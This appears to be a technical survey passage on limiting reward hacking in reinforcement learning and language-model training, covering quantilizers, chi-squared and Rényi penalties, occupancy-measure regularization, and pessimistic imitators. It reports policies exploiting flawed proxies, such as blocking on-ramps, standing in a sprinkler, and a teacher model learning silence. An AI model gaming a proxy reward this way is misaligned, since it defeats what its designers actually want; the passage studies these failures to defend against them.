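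## Replacing KL with penalties that limit large probability ratios

Instead of capping the reward, a designer can limit how much more likely a response is under the new policy than under the baseline. KL divergence limits this only weakly because it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

### A hard cap on the ratio

The strictest alternative is the *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the baseline's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the baseline's own probabilities. Responses in that fraction become $1/q$ times as likely, and all others get probability zero. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

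$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,w(y)\,c(y)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so the bound holds even when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, and it covers harms that nobody thought to measure. If the baseline's responses do a dollar of damage on average, those of a top-10% quantilizer do at most ten dollars on average. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

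No policy with the same cap has a higher average proxy reward, because the quantilizer already gives the best-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-$n$ has the same guarantee with $n$ in place of $1/q$, since its ratio never exceeds $n$, but it raises the average proxy reward less. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 raises it by 1.54 standard deviations and the top-10% quantilizer by 1.755.

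That quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. The table shows how common a rare harm or a rare success could become if a designer enforced only one of these three limits.

| Limit | Harm that the baseline causes once in a million tries | Problem that the baseline solves once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 2.30 nats | 20% | 43% |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
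| Ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 1% |

A limit on probability ratios applies equally to rare harms and rare successes. A cap on the ratio therefore gives excellent protection against rare harms but makes hard problems, where successes are rare, nearly unlearnable. A chi-squared penalty falls between the cap and KL in both protection and ease of learning.

In a task with many decisions, the cap on the probability ratio has to apply to the whole sequence, because a cap of 10 on each of ten decisions would allow a sequence to become ten billion times more likely than under the baseline.

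### What a correlation with the true reward can certify

To certify an improvement, Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. Let $Z$ be the true reward and $P$ the proxy, both measured in standard deviations from their averages under the baseline, and let $w$ be the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. With $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average under the baseline, the true gain $G$, the proxy gain $g$ and the chi-squared divergence are

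$$G=\mathbb{E}_0[(w-1)Z],\qquad g=\mathbb{E}_0[(w-1)P],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_0[(w-1)^2].$$

The difference $P-rZ$ has variance $1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, then gives $g-rG\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and so

$$G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues found the sharper bound, which appeared in the first section, by solving for the worst possible true reward with Lagrange multipliers. There is also a shorter route. Write the true reward as $Z=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,N$, where $N$ has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. Split the change in policy the same way, as $w-1=gP+v$, where $v$ has no correlation with the proxy and a mean square of $\chi^2-g^2$. Multiplying the two and averaging leaves

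$$G=r\,g+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_0[vN]\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the part of the policy change that is not proportional to the proxy score. In the worst case, the true reward penalizes exactly this part. Such a reward satisfies the assumption, so no stronger bound follows from $r$ alone. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the entire change, and when the proxy is weak, it can guarantee only about half as much. Both bounds are positive when $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-g^2/\chi^2}$.

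The next table uses the sharper bound for a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores. Certified gains are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Certified gain at r = 0.9 | Certified gain at r = 0.8 | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 9 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
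| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.78 | −3.62 | 0.96 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.81 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Chi-squared optimum, β = 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.14 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The top-10% policy is certified to improve at a correlation of 0.9 but not at 0.8. A negative certified gain doesn't mean that the policy will do harm. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the policy's true gain would be 1.58 at $r=0.9$ and 1.40 at $r=0.8$. The certified gains are lower because they must hold for every true reward with the same correlation.

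The last two rows have equal proxy gains, but the chi-squared optimum certifies far more. Maximizing $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\chi^2$, where $r$ is now the training reward, gives

$$w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{2\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Above $\lambda$ the ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, which keeps $v$ small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, it never exceeds 6, while the KL optimum's exponential ratio can reach about 22,000.

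The choice of penalty matters less with a pass/fail proxy, because under either penalty the probability ratio takes one value for all passing responses and another for all failing ones. As a result, $v$ is zero and the true gain is exactly $r\,g$.

### Long tasks and occupancy measures

Both bounds compare occupancy measures, which can differ greatly in a long task even when the action probabilities are close. Suppose a patient can enter a dangerous, permanent condition. At each decision, the baseline has a 0.01% chance of causing it and a new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.036 nats per decision. But at $\gamma=0.99$, the patient spends 50% of the discounted time in the condition under the new policy and 1% under the baseline, so the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is at least 24.

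Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared at any strength. For each such penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy in which some policy scores higher than the baseline on the penalized objective but has a lower true return.

Nobody can compute an occupancy ratio directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell which of the two policies produced a given situation and action. A perfect discriminator's log-odds equal the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from each reward and trains the policy with PPO.

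### Results in five environments

Besides insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues tested four tasks. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars drive among human drivers. The true reward measures commute time but the proxy measures average speed, so the unpenalized policy learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out some political costs. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For a chat model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

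The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chat model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
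| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

For insulin, nearly all the benefit came from switching to occupancy measures, and chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. With the chat model, its advantage over KL was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. These results are therefore weak evidence for replacing KL in ordinary chat training.

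A penalty can prevent most of the available improvement. In the pandemic results, chi-squared on occupancy achieved only 11% of the gain available from training on the true reward, and a variant that applied KL only to the situations visited, not the actions, achieved 21%. In traffic, that variant had a good median of −1.34, but the standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

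Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. Liu and colleagues avoid this in the same five environments. Their *Max-Min* method trains directly on the sharper bound. They searched for the $r$ that gave the best worst-case return and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. These values are training settings, not estimates of the real correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$ yet.

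Max-Min had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. It had an obvious advantage in worst-case returns because it trains on nearly the same quantity. A more informative test evaluated trained policies on 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

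A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, so the adversary can change only the weights. This makes the worst case less extreme, and the designer can see from the adversary's weights which features the policy is most likely to exploit. This version lost its advantage when the test included features that were missing from training.

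### Chi-squared preference optimization

For language models, researchers have mostly replaced the correlation with the average size of the reward error. Let $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]$ be the proxy's mean squared error on the baseline's responses, and let $C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]=1+\chi^2$ measure how well the baseline covers a policy. Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wX]\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}\ \le\ \beta\,C_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

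The last step holds for any positive β, because $(\sqrt{\beta C_\pi}-\varepsilon/(2\sqrt\beta))^2$ can't be negative. It explains why chi-squared suits this purpose. The penalty $\beta C_\pi$ grows at least as fast as the harm that the error can do, apart from a constant. If $\pi^*$ maximizes the proxy reward minus $\beta C_\pi$, its shortfall from any desired policy $\pi^\dagger$ is therefore limited:

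$$J_R(\pi^\dagger)-J_R(\pi^*)\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}}+\beta\,C_{\pi^\dagger}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

At $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}})$ the right-hand side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}}$. If the desired policy is the baseline, coverage is 1, and the bound becomes a safe-improvement guarantee with a slack of $2\varepsilon$. For a problem that the baseline solves 10% of the time, a policy that always answers correctly has a coverage of 10. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ the shortfall is then at most 0.32, so the trained model is right at least 68% of the time. As with other pessimistic methods, the bound doesn't depend on the coverage of other policies.

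Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line. Where DPO has $\ln w$, it has

$$\phi(w)=w+\ln w.$$

This corresponds to a penalty of $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL})$. DPO's derivation requires recovering each response's reward from the policy, which is impossible if the response has zero probability. A pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, but adding the KL term keeps them all positive.

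Their theorem bounds the error from limited data, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the shortfall from a desired policy is proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}/n}$. It also contains a factor of $e^{2M}$, where $M$ is the range of the rewards. For a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that if people's preferences are too inconsistent for any reward to explain, no algorithm can offer a guarantee based only on the coverage of the desired policy.

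One of their examples shows the difference from DPO. Half the time, a baseline policy gives a response with reward 0.5. Two other responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. All remaining responses have reward 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, which leaves the reward model no evidence about which one is good. Suppose it gives the high reward to the wrong one and scores everything else correctly.

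At β = 0.05, DPO's optimal policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and averages a true reward of 0.02, well below the baseline's 0.25. The chi-squared version gives that response 0.5% of the time and averages 0.50. Raising β to 0.15 would increase DPO's average to 0.47, but the designer would have to know that the smaller value was dangerous. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO's remaining shortfall shrinks much more slowly than the chi-squared version's as data accumulate.

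An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The model wrote summaries, and GPT-4o judged them against a fixed comparison. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the chi-squared version won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, the chi-squared version won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while the chi-squared version stayed between 50% and 53%.

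The chi-squared version adds a term to KL, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. Its main benefit in this experiment was therefore that it tolerated a poorly chosen β or too much training. At their best settings, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Best-of-n and a pessimistic alternative

Best-of-n has a coverage of $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. The reward error can therefore mislead it by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, which grows with every extra sample. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that its shortfall from a desired policy is at most about

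$$\frac{C_{\pi^\dagger}}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. A large $n$ is necessary to find good responses and a small $n$ to limit the effect of errors, and one number can't do both jobs well. The best compromise makes the shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and they show that no choice of $n$ does better on every problem. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 0.01, ten times $\varepsilon$.

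No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^\dagger}}$ on every problem, so the chi-squared guarantee is within a factor of eight of the best possible. Best-of-n also comes close to this limit if the desired policy's largest probability ratio, and not just its average ratio, is small. On mathematics problems with a right or wrong answer, the largest and average ratios are equal for a policy that always answers correctly, because all correct answers have the same ratio.

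*Inference-time pessimism*, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, samples from the chi-squared optimum without training anything.

1. Draw $N$ responses from the baseline and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the scores exceed it by β on average, counting scores below the threshold as zero.
3. Go through the responses in turn, and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over $\lambda$. Return the first one accepted.

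Suppose five responses score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The threshold is 0.47, and the method chooses the top three responses 53%, 33% and 13% of the time. Best-of-5 would always choose the first. With more samples, best-of-n keeps moving toward the most overrated response, while the pessimistic method settles on a fixed distribution that depends on β. The pessimistic method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, whereas sampling from the KL optimum in the same way would take a number exponential in $1/\beta$.

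Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models, and compared it with best-of-n at n = 8,192. The clearest difference was on school mathematics with the smallest reward model. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the baseline, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy on the same questions by 12% to 13%. Many of the other differences were also too small to be significant.

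The comparison favors the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed $n$ at a very large value. Best-of-n improved on the baseline before its accuracy fell, so a smaller $n$ could have avoided much of the loss. In practice, the pessimistic method lets someone who has found a good β add samples without worrying about when to stop.

### Rényi budgets for heavy-tailed rewards

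Rényi divergence connects all these limits, since its order $\alpha$ runs from KL at 1 through chi-squared at 2 to the hard cap at infinity. The policy with the highest reward within a budget of order $\alpha>1$ has

$$w(y)\ \propto\ \max\{0,\ r(y)-\lambda\}^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At order 2, the ratio increases linearly with reward above the threshold, as in the chi-squared optimum. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the ratios of all responses above the threshold approach the same value, as in a quantilizer.

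For heavy-tailed rewards, any order above 1 can make a decisive difference. Zhang and colleagues study rewards whose chance of exceeding $t$ in size is at most $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, which are heavy-tailed when $\theta<1$. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the expected reward, which a fixed KL budget does not. A simpler bound, which follows from Hölder's inequality, shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|r|\ \le\ e^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|r|^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

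The right-hand side is finite whenever the power of the reward that appears there has a finite average under the baseline. This holds at every order above 1 for the rewards Zhang and colleagues study, but only at orders above 1.5 for the Pareto reward from the previous section, which exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$.

At order 2, the same argument shows that the proxy reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. The Pareto reward has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 9 can gain at most 2.6 points. The policy that averaged 15,000 at a KL of 0.0005 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{17}$.

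Rényi divergence has to be limited by a budget, because a penalty with a fixed β can still fail. If rewards under the baseline follow a Pareto distribution, restricting the baseline to rewards above 1,000 raises expected reward by about 1,500 points, but the divergence is only 21 nats at every order. Raising the threshold further increases the reward by more than the penalty. This happens because Rényi divergence is a logarithm, so it stays small even when probability ratios are very large. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is a billion, which makes it safer to use as a penalty with a fixed β.

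Zhang and colleagues used an order-preserving transformation to make a reward model's scores heavy-tailed, then trained language models on them. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties limited the extreme rewards and kept the proxy reward more closely aligned with the stronger evaluator. The experiment supports the mechanism, but because the tails were artificial, it can't show how often ordinary training needs this protection.

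### Where these guarantees run out

A small sample of trusted judgments may not be enough to show whether $r$ is high enough. If 100 judgments of baseline responses give a correlation of 0.85, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.90, which includes values below the 0.81 that the top-10% policy needs. With 1,000 judgments, the interval would be about 0.83 to 0.87, entirely above 0.81. Heavy-tailed errors make the estimate less reliable, since a sample without the rare, badly overrated responses gives a correlation that is too high. They also make estimates of $\varepsilon$ less reliable.

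The bounds also exclude anything the baseline never does. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still visited situations the baseline never reaches, because its discriminator was trained too little to recognize them. Training the discriminator longer reduced those visits and improved worst-case returns. But the error in their estimated ratios is only guaranteed to shrink with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as much data. Underestimating a ratio makes the penalty too small where the policy has moved farthest from the baseline.

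Even when the correlation is known and the ratios are exact, the bound may not certify any improvement. For every $r$ below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet their bound is never positive. The sharper bound isn't positive there either, since the two change sign together. In these environments, the proxy varies partly between situations that the policy can't choose. The same problem arises for a chat model, which can't choose its prompts. If the proxy and the true reward agree mostly about which prompts are easy, their correlation is little help in choosing a response.

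A penalty can also fail at every strength. Suppose the desired policy gains 1 point of proxy reward at a divergence of 2, and an exploiting policy gains 3 points at a divergence of 3. The desired policy beats the baseline only if the penalty weight β is below 0.5, and it beats the exploiting policy only if β is above 2, so no β ranks it first. A better divergence measure might put the exploiting policy at 9 and leave the desired policy at 2, and then any β between 0.29 and 0.5 would work. A designer can check for this problem before training with a few examples of good and bad behavior.

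| Limit | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the ratio | The baseline's average costs are tolerable | No expected cost exceeds $1/q$ times the baseline's | Rare successes stay rare, and the true reward may still fall |
| Chi-squared on occupancy measures | A known correlation, and no behavior outside the baseline's | A lower bound on the true gain, which may be negative | A second network to estimate ratios, and much of the possible gain if the proxy is weak |
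| Chi-squared preference optimization | Bradley–Terry preferences and a flexible enough network | With enough comparisons, nearly matches any well-covered policy | Very large constants, and a β that depends on unknown coverage |
| Inference-time pessimism | A small mean squared reward error on baseline responses | A limited shortfall that doesn't grow with more samples | Many samples for every prompt |
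| Rényi budget | A high enough moment of the reward is finite | A finite limit on proxy gains, even with heavy tails | Slower progress on rare successes, with no promise about the true reward |

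## Using a baseline that is learned, imperfect or unsafe

All these limits measure distance from a baseline, so their usefulness depends on the baseline. Often the trusted policy is the behavior of a doctor or a group of writers, whose action probabilities are unknown. Training then uses a model fitted to their recorded decisions, and a guarantee relative to that model holds for the people only as far as the model matches them.

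### Estimating the baseline from the log

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for actions with little data, so it has to know them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) replaces them with the action frequencies in the log. If a doctor gave a certain dose 4 of the 40 times a situation came up, the estimated probability is 10%, with a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

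Suppose an algorithm that knows the true baseline has a slack of $\zeta$ and a failure probability of $\delta$. Simão and colleagues show that with the estimated baseline, the slack relative to the true one becomes

$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

and the failure probability becomes $\delta+2\delta'$. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $N$ counts trajectories, not steps, because the steps within one trajectory depend on each other. For the earlier gridworld with 25 situations and 4 actions, keeping the extra term to 0.1 at $\delta'=0.05$ takes about 25 million trajectories. No setting of the algorithm removes this term. If one did, a designer could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of nearly matching that policy.

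In one informal step, the proof applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the log, because the log is at least as likely under that baseline as under the true one. The theorem also requires an algorithm that already has a guarantee. Simão and colleagues also apply it to Soft-SPIBB, but Scholl and colleagues later showed that Soft-SPIBB's original safety proof fails.

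The simulated helicopter experiment shows how much performance drops when the baseline is estimated by a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The true baseline scores 2.27, and each result comes from 1,000 logs.

| Method | Average, 3,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline | Average, 10,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated baseline alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3% |
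| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Deep Q-network, no baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 8% |

With the smaller log, SPIBB with an estimated baseline matches the true baseline on average, but 42% of its runs don't beat it. The larger log nearly closes the gap. In random environments with 50 situations, about 100 trajectories were enough for the worst 1% of runs to perform about the same with either baseline.

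Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, also found that SPIBB does significantly worse when it has to estimate the baseline. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the log has enough examples of it and its estimated value is at least the baseline's. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to the clinician instead of imitating an estimated baseline. A clinician must therefore be available, so the algorithm suits a decision aid better than an automatic insulin pump.

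### When a fitted baseline is overconfident

For continuous actions, the usual model of an expert is a neural network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation in each situation. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the predicted standard deviation is small near the demonstrations and falls almost to zero away from them. The network is fit only to the demonstrated situations, so nothing keeps the predicted standard deviation large elsewhere.

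The KL divergence between two normal distributions shows why this matters:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the new policy gives 11 units of insulin on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted baseline averages 10 units with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 1, 97 nats if it is 0.1, and about 10,000 nats if it is 0.01. The pull on the policy's average toward 10 units also grows, in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. If $\sigma_0$ shrinks in unfamiliar situations, the penalty is strongest where the fitted average is little more than a guess.

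To isolate the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed a baseline's average actions so that they earned 60% of the best return, and changed only the variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned slowly or not at all. A lower limit on the variance prevents numerical overflow but doesn't restore learning, because the baseline's variance is still no higher in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Combining several networks didn't fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

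They fixed this with a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new situation and the demonstrated ones, and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. They tested it on a simulated robotic hand that learns to open a door from 25 demonstrations. When they gave every baseline the same average actions, the policies trained with network-based uncertainty succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The Gaussian process requires more computation. On a running robot, it increased the time for a round of training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 demonstrated steps, and to 47 with 15,000.

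This repair weakens the penalty where there are no demonstrations. That is useful for a robot exploring a simulator, but it would be a poor safeguard if the reward were wrong.

### Why an uncertain imitator leaves room for bad behavior

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. The paper's imitator is Bayesian. It averages the predictions of many models of a trusted person, weighting each model by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicts the record. The argument has five steps.

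1. Some models fit the whole record but predict strange behavior after an event that has never happened. Earlier data can't rule them out.
2. When such an event occurs, the imitator must therefore give some probability to behavior the person would never show.
3. If the models that predict a certain behavior have a combined weight of 1/1,000, a policy can adopt that behavior at a KL cost of at most $\ln 1{,}000=6.9$ nats.
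4. This is the cost for the policy's whole future. Once it has acted strangely for a while, the imitator expects more of the same, and further strange actions add little.
5. A policy trained on a flawed reward can imitate the person until such an event occurs, then use its KL budget to switch.

A penalty toward an imitator can fail to keep the policy close to the person being imitated, partly because of the direction of the divergence. Fitting the imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but together they don't bound KL(policy‖person). If the person never takes an action and both the imitator and the policy take it 1% of the time, the first two divergences can be about 0.01 and 0 nats, while the third is infinite.

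Their theorem assumes that the imitator is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized predictor that considers every computable model and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, where the length is that of its program in bits. Suppose an event $E$ occurs for the first time. For any level of expected reward below the maximum, as the predictor itself forecasts it, some policy $\pi$ exceeds that level and satisfies

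$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\xi)\ <\ \ln 2\,\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the imitator and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, which is the reward function $U$, a test for whether the event has happened, or a number $u$ that determines when the search for a good policy stops. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search. (The paper divides by $\ln 2$, which gives a looser bound than the multiplication its proof supports.) The trusted person's behavior doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

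Under this bound, even a 100-byte program (800 bits) allows a KL of up to 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats fails. It is more relevant to long-running agents, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens. It also proves only that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the bound, and training may not find it. The theorem doesn't establish that such a high reward would be disastrous, which is a separate assumption.

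### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model without chat training. Mixtral played a student in a conversation and also served as the baseline for a teacher, whose policy they trained with PPO. The teacher earned reward when a separate sentiment model scored the student's replies as positive, a goal that looks ordinary but is flawed. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's network kept the total KL from the baseline within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

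With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned half a point per reply because empty replies counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with only moderate success. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%.

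When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length but kept the total KL budget the same, the KL per token halved. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. A low KL per token is therefore not evidence that a policy behaves normally in long conversations.

If a policy within 10 nats of the baseline always shows some behavior, the baseline must show it at least once in $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent that often, so they infer that the policy was farther from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often transcripts of silent teachers appear in the training data. Web text includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have predicted its training data accurately and still been a poor model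 of a teacher.

The experiment's budgets are realistic for ordinary training, since a long response can easily reach 10 nats in total. But it used only six trained policies and one crude reward, and it didn't test whether imitators are especially open to *reward-maximizing* behavior. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Chat training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned and tested. If they trust that model because of its own record, its differences from the people it imitates matter less, though their tests may have missed rare behavior.

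### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

1. Rank the models of the person by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
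4. Use the leftover probability to ask the person what to do.

The table applies this to three models of a doctor, with $\alpha=0.05$.

| | Standard dose | Large dose | Double dose | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with weight 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Model with weight 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Model with weight 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Bayesian average | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

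Relative to the Bayesian average, always giving a double dose costs 3.9 nats. Relative to the pessimistic imitator, the cost is infinite.

If the true model of the person has prior weight $w$, it stays among the retained models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least its KL from the person, so a KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. The constraint still has KL's other weaknesses, including those with heavy-tailed rewards.

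The price is human attention. With $\theta_t$ as the probability of asking at step $t$, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer, but they needn't stop. For instance, asking with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ satisfies such a bound and leads to about 2,000 questions in a million steps.

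In a toy problem, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, some 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it queried the human agent 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on queries would be about $2\times10^{50}$, which would allow one at every step. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the low number of queries seen in the experiment, where the true model was among the candidates.

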